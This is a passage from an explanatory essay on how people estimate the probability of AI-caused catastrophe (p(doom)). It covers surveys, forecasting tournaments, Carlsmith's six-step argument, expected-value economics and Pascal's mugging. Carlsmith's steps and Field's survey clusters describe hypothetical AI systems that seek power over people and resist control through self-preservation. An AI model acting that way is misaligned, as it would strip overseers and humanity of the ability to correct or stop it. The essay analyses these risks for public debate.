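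Forecasting models don't provide much basis for these probabilities either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform about as many operations as a brain. The number of operations in a brain is uncertain, and even an exact figure wouldn't show whether the system would do what people wanted. Published p(doom) figures are therefore judgments, sometimes combined with calculations.

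### Can a track record help?

A judgment may still deserve trust if the person who makes it has often been right before. The best forecasters of political events are known as superforecasters. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with help from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent twenty years studying forecasts, brought superforecasters and AI experts together for a tournament that lasted months. It asked them, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and offered them money for persuading one another.

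Few participants changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, read the participants' written reasons and found hardly any quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

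Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction, and they argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts before a standard scoring rule reliably ranked the first forecaster above the second.

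That result depends heavily on the mix of events. Only one event in a hundred falls below the second forecaster's floor, so the error is hard to detect among ordinary questions. It would show quickly on a test made up entirely of rare events. For example, a forecaster might give each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If her figures were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the disasters happened. Such a test could show researchers whether a forecaster inflates small risks in general, but not whether she inflates the risk of AI catastrophe.

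Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also penalizes a forecaster infinitely for saying 0% about something that then happens, but barely penalizes a slight exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation because, in their view, those who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. But this argument about the burden of proof gives no reason to think the risk is low. Many AI researchers have at least one obvious motive to underestimate the risk, since they earn their living from a technology they would rather believe is safe.

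### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on risk forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic activity. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% doesn't provide one. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* they didn't try to quantify probabilities, but they called the future they described the "median outcome", which is a rough claim about probability.

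In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the policy question in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that a government measure needs an unusually strong justification when it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, when it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and when it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They would rather governments made society more resilient to misuse, which doesn't require settling p(doom) first.

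One reader of the 2024 essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make matters worse. The reader liked the idea of policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

This objection is strongest when someone has to make a specific decision. Suppose a regulator can delay a new model by six months. She would order the delay if she thought the model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe, but not if she thought the chance was one in a million. If she declines to estimate the risk and lets the company go ahead, she has acted as if she believed the lower figure, and she can't defend the decision by saying she never gave a number. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quotes recommends starting from such thresholds, since p(doom) matters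 only as it relates to specific decisions.

The reply establishes less than some forecasters would like. The regulator needs to know which side of her threshold the risk falls on, and the difference between 3% and 4% rarely affects that. She may also have turned down the delay because she thought it wouldn't work. Some measures, such as better security at AI companies, are worth having at almost any level of risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is good for those measures. It is less useful for a decision with no middle option, such as whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

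Another reader of the same essay pointed out that p(doom) doesn't specify what people will do about the danger. An astronomer can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies build the systems and work on controlling them at the same time. One forecaster may say 5% because they think AI is fairly safe, while another may say 5% because they think it is very dangerous but expect governments to step in. If governments relaxed on hearing the second forecaster's figure, the assumption behind it would no longer hold.

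In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster on its panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anyone will at least be able to check forecasts like this in a few years, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer milestones.

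### What the surveys asked

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, whose *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About half of them answered a general question on how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

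AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the main figures. Two other surveys used quite different definitions. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views in between.

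| Survey | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, late 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Same tournament | Superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
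| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe weakening of humanity | None given | Median 10%, mean 18% | Smartmania |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future | 2050 | Highest answers 60–80%; no average reported | Omni |

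The "median 10%" that people now quote is a real survey result, but it includes futures in which people survive without power over their own fate, so it doesn't mean that the typical AI researcher sees a 10% chance of everybody dying. The question as reported has no deadline, whereas Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the death of all humans within ten years. The researchers also answered before most of the events that alarmed the public in 2026, and only about a tenth of those AI Impacts contacted replied.

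Critics worry about low response rates because people who care about the subject may be more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues tested the 2023 sample for this and found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. Such a test can show that, say, senior researchers weren't missing, but not what the majority who didn't respond thought about extinction.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some of the 2023 respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid way of failing to mind. A writer could therefore choose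 whichever median they wanted from the same survey.

The definition of catastrophe can matter even more. The Delphi experts' threshold of $100 billion is less than a single severe hurricane can cost, so their long list of risks above 10% has little to do with extinction. Their study does address the baseline problem, because the experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies adopt practical safeguards. Under that assumption, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five.

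The Forecasting Research Institute's recent panel had a different problem with definitions, which was when to count AI as the cause of a catastrophe. Its members considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. If AI soon plays some part in every laboratory and army, it will play some part in most pandemics and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who attributed a smaller share of catastrophic risk to AI rejected this idea and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. Two forecasters who expected the same number of deaths could therefore give different figures for the risk from AI.

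The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) makes much the same mistake as the Irish Times did. It changes Hubinger's deadline from the next ten years to "this decade", about six years sooner, though the article itself gives his period correctly.

### Medians, means and who gets asked

In 2023 the mean answer to AI Impacts' general question was more than three times the median. The median is the middle answer, so it stays the same whether the most worried respondents say 30% or 90%, while the mean rises with their answers. Between the two latest rounds the median doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by less than two points. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that researchers' fear had doubled or that it had hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in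 opinion may be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

When forecasters combine estimates, the result depends on which average they use. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the simple mean is about 26%. The geometric mean of their odds, which gives more weight to the low estimate, is about 9%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Readers disputed the choice of average in the paper's forum discussion, where one participant defended the geometric mean of odds but granted that there was a reasonable case for simple means too.

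A single person making a decision should usually use the simple mean. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and thinks the two equally likely, should act as if it were about 5%. Most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the risk is large, though Bates may well be right that it is probably small. Averaging the opinions of many people is harder to justify, because nobody knows that each respondent is equally likely to be right.

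A high average also means little if the sample is unusual. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. According to Smartmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

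Published numbers can also influence later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing and selection. Kauk may have found an extreme case when he asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written. If so, a chatbot's answer may not be an independent check on the 10% figure.

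### Why experts disagree

In the tournament, more discussion didn't bring the two camps together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind their probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements rather than only give a probability.

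The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge on their own. If a forecaster's p(doom) follows from one of these views, averaging across the two groups gives a number that hardly anyone in either group believes.

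About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Some must have agreed with both, so experts don't divide neatly into those who dismiss the danger and those who fear it. The two views are consistent, because a danger can deserve research even if people exaggerate it.

The least worried respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining these concepts better would help. He may be right, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the pattern doesn't show that reading the arguments makes people worry. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and they were somewhat less familiar with practical machine learning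 than their colleagues.

In Svenska Dagbladet's survey, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. A survey that reports only an average has to leave this last group out, although their answer may describe the evidence most accurately.

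### Six premises multiplied together

Some forecasters try to improve on a single overall guess by splitting the question into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the results. Suppose a catastrophe requires six premises to be true, and the probability of each assumes that the ones before it hold. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 26%. At 60% each it is 4.7%, and at 40% it is 0.4%. Halving every estimate from 80% to 40% makes the final estimate 64 times smaller.

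Pinker's complaint about chains of assumptions therefore applies even when each assumption seems likely. A reader who gives each of six steps an 80% chance may think the final outcome is likely too, but the chance that all six happen is only about one in four.

But splitting a claim into steps can also make it look too improbable, a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is as likely as not would need to give each of the six premises about 89% to reach 50%. Few people feel that sure of six separate things, and if they cautiously give each one 70%, they end up at 12%. They may also forget that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have already happened. If companies have deployed systems that seek power, safeguards have presumably failed already, so a further failure is more likely than it looks today. The result also covers only one route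 to disaster.

Breaking survival into steps, instead of catastrophe, shows how large this bias is. Suppose six things have to go *right* for humanity to survive, and each again has an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The same reasonable-sounding 80% produces a moderate risk in one case and a probable disaster in the other, only because the forecaster broke a different outcome into steps. A careful forecaster would do the calculation both ways and, where the answers disagree, reconsider the individual estimates.

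The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who circulated *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. He considered the period up to 2070 and gave these probabilities, each conditional on the previous steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their strategic situation: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
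3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still be tempted to deploy: 40%.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the inputs can produce a revision of that size. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the result. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell 40% from 46% on any of these questions, so 5% and 10% are both compatible with much the same beliefs. Carlsmith's list is still useful because critics can say which step they doubt, whereas LeCun's remark about nuclear war gives them much less detail to dispute.

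Sometimes the forecaster doesn't trust the product of the probabilities either. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers 11 possible reasons to expect a good outcome, such as the hope that a misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity. The writer's first calculation gave a p(doom) of about 37.5%. That seemed far too high, so the writer adjusted it for various biases and arrived at 3.38%. This adjustment, which was also a matter of judgment, cut the estimate by a factor of eleven. A year later, after some of the 11 probabilities had changed, the figure was 17.42%.

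## Does a small chance of an enormous loss justify the attention?

One forecaster's estimate of the danger rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year. A change that large may lead readers to ignore such estimates, but defenders of the warnings reply that either number would be alarming. A patient whose surgeon put the chance of death between 3% and 17% would want to discuss it before consenting to surgery. The subject can therefore deserve attention even if, as critics say, nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe.

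### "Big bang, low bar"

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) states the principle behind this reply in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Pilots and surgeons already follow this principle, using checklists for things that hardly ever happen. Price thinks public commentators forget it because it has no catchy name, whereas every science journalist knows that correlation is not causation, and readers can hold them to that. He offers his title as a slogan to make the principle about risk just as familiar.

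He mainly criticizes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives", compared it to a magician's sleight of hand, and contrasted it with serious discussion of actual risks. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

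Price objects that the editors couldn't have known they were right about the danger, though he doesn't claim they were wrong. Leading researchers had raised the concern, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and *Nature* had no comparable body of expertise to set against them. Price admits that major figures in the field stand on both sides, but he argues that dismissing the concern requires much stronger evidence than looking into it. If everyone follows the editors' advice and the editors are wrong, everyone could die, whereas looking into an imaginary problem would only waste some people's time. An earlier version of the essay, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), also makes the simpler objection that the editors seemed to assume people can't worry about two things at once.

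Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse than wasting some tests. Criminal courts err in the other direction, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

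His longest example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned six months ahead that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against flying. Their managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official on the conference call said he was appalled, another asked whether he was supposed to wait until April, and the managers overruled the engineers. All seven crew members died. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much more accurate.

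The Challenger story is a good argument for listening to engineers, but it supports warnings about AI less than it first seems to. Thiokol's staff had designed the part they were worried about and could explain how cold would make it fail, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Price acknowledges this difference but says less about how little the engineers were asking for, which was to wait for warmer weather. If they had asked NASA to give up spaceflight, the managers would have had to weigh much more than the condition of a seal.

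The safety standard Price suggests for AI has a similar problem. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species from AI. But forecasters who can't tell 1% from 10% can't show that a risk is below one in ten million, so a government that applied the limit strictly could never approve a powerful system, however safe it was. Price doesn't call for that. His principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, and a government needs further reasons before it forbids anything.

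### Studying, guarding and stopping

A small chance of catastrophe may justify studying the danger without justifying heavy spending on it, let alone a halt to AI development. For example, an asteroid large enough to threaten human survival strikes about every 150 million years, so the chance in any given century is about one in 1.5 million. Governments pay astronomers to look for such asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a much smaller one to see whether it could change its course, but nobody proposes moving the population underground.

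Investigating the danger from AI requires paying researchers and takes up some space in newspapers, so little is lost if the danger proves imaginary. Moderate precautions, such as tests before release, better security at AI companies and outside audits, cost more and slow the companies down somewhat. Halting development would delay all of AI's benefits, and a government would have to impose the halt on people who have harmed nobody.

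People on both sides treat one of these responses as if it implied another. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, argues that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once. Perhaps they should if they believe that, but the signatories only endorsed treating the risk as a global priority, which a person can support while thinking the danger unlikely or decades away. People who warn of catastrophe make the opposite mistake when they call for a ban just because nobody can rule it out.

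The same distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between Price's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the restriction. Those who refuse to study a risk bear the burden of justifying their refusal, because a needless study wastes only a little money. But a needless ban seriously harms people who have done nothing wrong, so on bans Price's own example of the criminal court supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

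### Counting only people now alive

To apply the idea of expected loss to a measure against extinction, multiply three numbers:

expected lives saved = people at risk × probability of extinction × share of the risk that the measure removes

If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, a measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save, on average, 8 million lives (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1). This figure counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

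American government agencies put a dollar value on saving lives when they write safety rules, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The agencies use roughly that value. The table applies it to the same measure at different levels of risk.

| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved by removing a tenth of the risk | Value at $10 million a life |
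|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 million | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.8 | $8 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.08 | $800,000 |

The top row is no guide for setting a budget, because it applies an American price to people in much poorer countries and comes to most of what the world produces in a year. The bottom rows are more useful. If the risk of human extinction is one in ten billion, a measure that removed a tenth of it would save less than a tenth of one life in expectation, and a government could do more good by fixing a dangerous road junction.

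The calculation so far leaves out the deaths that the measure itself would cause. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one in twenty of these deaths through better medicine. Each year of delay would then lead to 3 million more deaths. If a year's delay also cut the extinction risk by a tenth, it would save an expected 8 million lives at a risk of 1%, which outweighs those deaths, but only 800,000 at a risk of 0.1%, which does not. The break-even point is a little under 0.4%, but it depends on invented inputs. Counting years of life instead of lives, for instance, would strengthen the case for delay, since extinction would also kill children, while most of the people whom better medicine would save are old.

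Some measures meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe could increase it. If only the careful companies stopped work, a careless one might build the first superintelligence. A pause that raised the risk by a given proportion would do more harm if the risk was already high. So the more likely someone thinks catastrophe is, the more reason they have to ask whether the careless companies would stop too.

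### What an economist would spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much spending on precautions would be worthwhile. Gilson (2026) describes the two disasters Jones considers. In one, somebody uses AI to kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus. In the other, a superintelligence, like an alien species, wipes people out, possibly without malice.

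Jones starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit it. He takes this as evidence that societies make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, though he doesn't claim that Americans chose the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. Since the money protects decades of remaining life, it makes sense to spread the cost over many years.

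His model also assumes that, with no precautions, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that the danger arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. People in the model care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. Giving weight to a single future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other uncertain inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in a third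 of them.

Spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile when the product of three numbers is above 1. In the baseline case, people value eliminating the removable risk at about 0.6 of a year's income, ten years are available, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, so the product is 3. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3, and the best amount to spend in Jones's model is zero. By the same approximation, spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 0.3%.

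In Jones's model, a one-in-1,000 chance of human extinction justifies no precautions because spending is assumed to reduce the risk very little. This assumption covers even the first dollars, which in practice would probably go to the cheapest and most obvious safeguards. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are much more hopeful. They consider spending less than $400 billion over a decade on vaccines, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect this to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the extinction risk by about 0.005 points, roughly a twentieth as much.

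Both figures rest on assumptions about what safety spending achieves, not on measurements. Jones tries a wide range of values. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know of ours, and find it plausible that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. If that assumption is right, their estimate of the benefit is cautious. They count only American lives, value each at $7 million, discount the benefit by 7% a year and still get $646 billion, well above the cost.

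Only about $10 billion of the package is for AI. By the same cautious method, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If it removed a tenth of the danger from AI, it would be worth spending even if that danger were only one in 6,500. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could therefore reject Jones's very large budget and still support a good deal of safety research.

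Jones assumes in this estimate that AI development will go ahead. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) asks whether it should. Jones supposes that AI greatly speeds up economic growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. If people value each doubling of income equally, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If each doubling matters less to them as they get richer, the limit falls to 2% or lower. But if AI also cured enough disease to halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a 25% risk, because it makes no difference to them whether they die of cancer or AI.

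This last result depends heavily on treating extinction as a large number of separate deaths. A sick 70-year-old might well accept the risk, but a healthy ten-year-old would be foolish to. The calculation also gives no weight to the loss of everything people hope will outlast them. Still, it is evidence against the view that a 1% risk obviously requires a halt. The same economist, valuing lives in much the same way, finds that a 1% risk can justify spending a tenth of national income on safety and can also be worth taking to get the technology.

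### Pascal and the mugger

If all that matters is probability times size, somebody can always claim a bigger size. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) illustrates this worry with a short comic dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 happy days in return for one, and Pascal, who has committed himself to acting on such calculations, hands over the wallet.

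In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a vast outcome outweighs any ordinary certain good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says this seems wrong because the fanatic gives up sure benefits for actions that almost certainly won't work. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to reduce the chance of an extremely bad outcome very slightly. A critic of AI warnings can compare the people who give them to Pascal's mugger, who asks for a wallet in return for an implausible promise of a vast number of happy days, with the threat of extinction replacing the promise.

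Fanaticism is hard to avoid. One way to avoid it is to count extra good for less and less as the world's total approaches a ceiling, so that a small enough chance can be turned down however much good is promised. But then the value of helping someone today depends on how much good the world already contains, including the lives of people who died long ago. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, objects that the choices of fanaticism's opponents end up depending on events in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that a rational person may be fairly fanatical or fairly unfanatical, but not completely either.

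The case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on philosophers settling this. Bostrom's mugger succeeds because he can raise his offer without limit. If only living people count, the most anyone can threaten is 8 billion deaths. If he threatened that many and Pascal again put the chance at one in 10 quadrillion, paying him off would save, on average, less than a millionth of a life, worth about eight dollars.

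Price's shorter reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a 1% chance of death over a decade is about ten times an American's chance of dying in a car crash, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Price's reply is weak because it relies on claimed probabilities, and the mugger could also have claimed a probability of 10%. Price says that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. That distinguishes Russell from the mugger, but Russell's guess is still not a measurement. The reply succeeds only if the evidence supports a probability of something like 1%.

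A subtler version of the objection concerns the chance that a particular action will help. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is in a pub and wants someone to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible claims about humanity's long future and to an infinitesimal chance that an everyday kindness will affect it. So even if the risk of extinction really were 1%, the case for buying the pint would still be Pascalian. Many AI policy proposals could have the same weakness. A measure that removes a tenth of a 1% risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which is an ordinary probability in public safety. But a large overall risk does not make it sensible to adopt a measure that removes only a billionth of it. Small contributions can still be reasonable, as a single vote is, when they are part of an effort that has a real chance of working.

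### Fear and precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a psychological objection. When an outcome is vivid and frightening, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. In one experiment he discusses, people were willing to pay only a little more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid a 1% chance of one. An audience that hears "even a small chance of losing everything" may react the same way whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

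This is a good reason to distrust public alarm as evidence. It doesn't refute anyone who multiplies the loss by its probability, which Sunstein says frightened people fail to do. But defenders who say "even a small chance" without saying how small invite that mistake. Price's slogan has the same fault, because it describes the threshold as low without specifying it.

Sunstein also criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an activity until someone shows it is safe. Taken literally, it forbids everything, including the precautions. For example, a ban on AI could leave people in a future pandemic without drugs that AI would have found, so nobody can prove that the ban is safe. For catastrophes he supports a more limited principle, under which governments should attend to the worst case even when it is unlikely. They may spend more than the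 expected loss to prevent it, as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the insurer expects to pay out, but they must still count the precaution's costs and any new dangers it brings.

Giving extra weight to deaths from extinction matters little unless a measure is close to the threshold for being worthwhile. If a government counted each such death as ten ordinary deaths, and the chance of extinction were one in a billion, a measure expected to save 0.8 lives would count as saving eight, which is still very little. If the chance were one in a hundred, the case for the measure would be strong even without the extra weight.

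Sunstein allows that a stricter rule can be reasonable in some cases where nobody can assign probabilities, which some critics say is the situation with AI. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It gives a clear answer if one option can lead to extinction and the other can't. It is less helpful if AI might kill everyone but might also save people from an engineered plague. A government then has to form some view of how likely each outcome is.

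### The queue of other disasters

*Nature*'s editors wanted attention for the harms AI does today. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and calls for attention to other catastrophes too. When it appeared in May 2023, the Covid pandemic was still going on, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun.

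People who study such dangers professionally mostly think all of them get too little attention. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites psychologists who find that people tend to play down extreme risks. In the preface, the astronomer Martin Rees adds that politicians have little reason to prepare for threats that probably won't arrive while they are in office. This is compatible with Sunstein's worry, because governments may neglect a danger for years and then overreact when it fills the news.

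If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a billion, the objection from rival disasters would be decisive. An inventive person could describe endless catastrophes with a chance that small, and no government could afford to prepare for them all. Very few have a chance of 1% or more. Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at about 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI and about 3% for one from an engineered pandemic. A government can prepare for all three, and the package Shulman and Thornley propose does so, with most of the money going to pandemic prevention.

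The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics still has some force. Nuclear weapons exist, and declassified records describe accidents and false alarms in which they were nearly used. Laboratories have accidentally released pathogens. Shulman and Thornley themselves call the estimates for AI the most speculative of the three. If two dangers have the same estimated probability but people understand one much better, the next million dollars may do more good there because people know how to spend it. But there may be cheaper discoveries left to make about the less familiar danger. These arguments affect how to divide a budget, but they don't justify ignoring AI.

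### What future generations add

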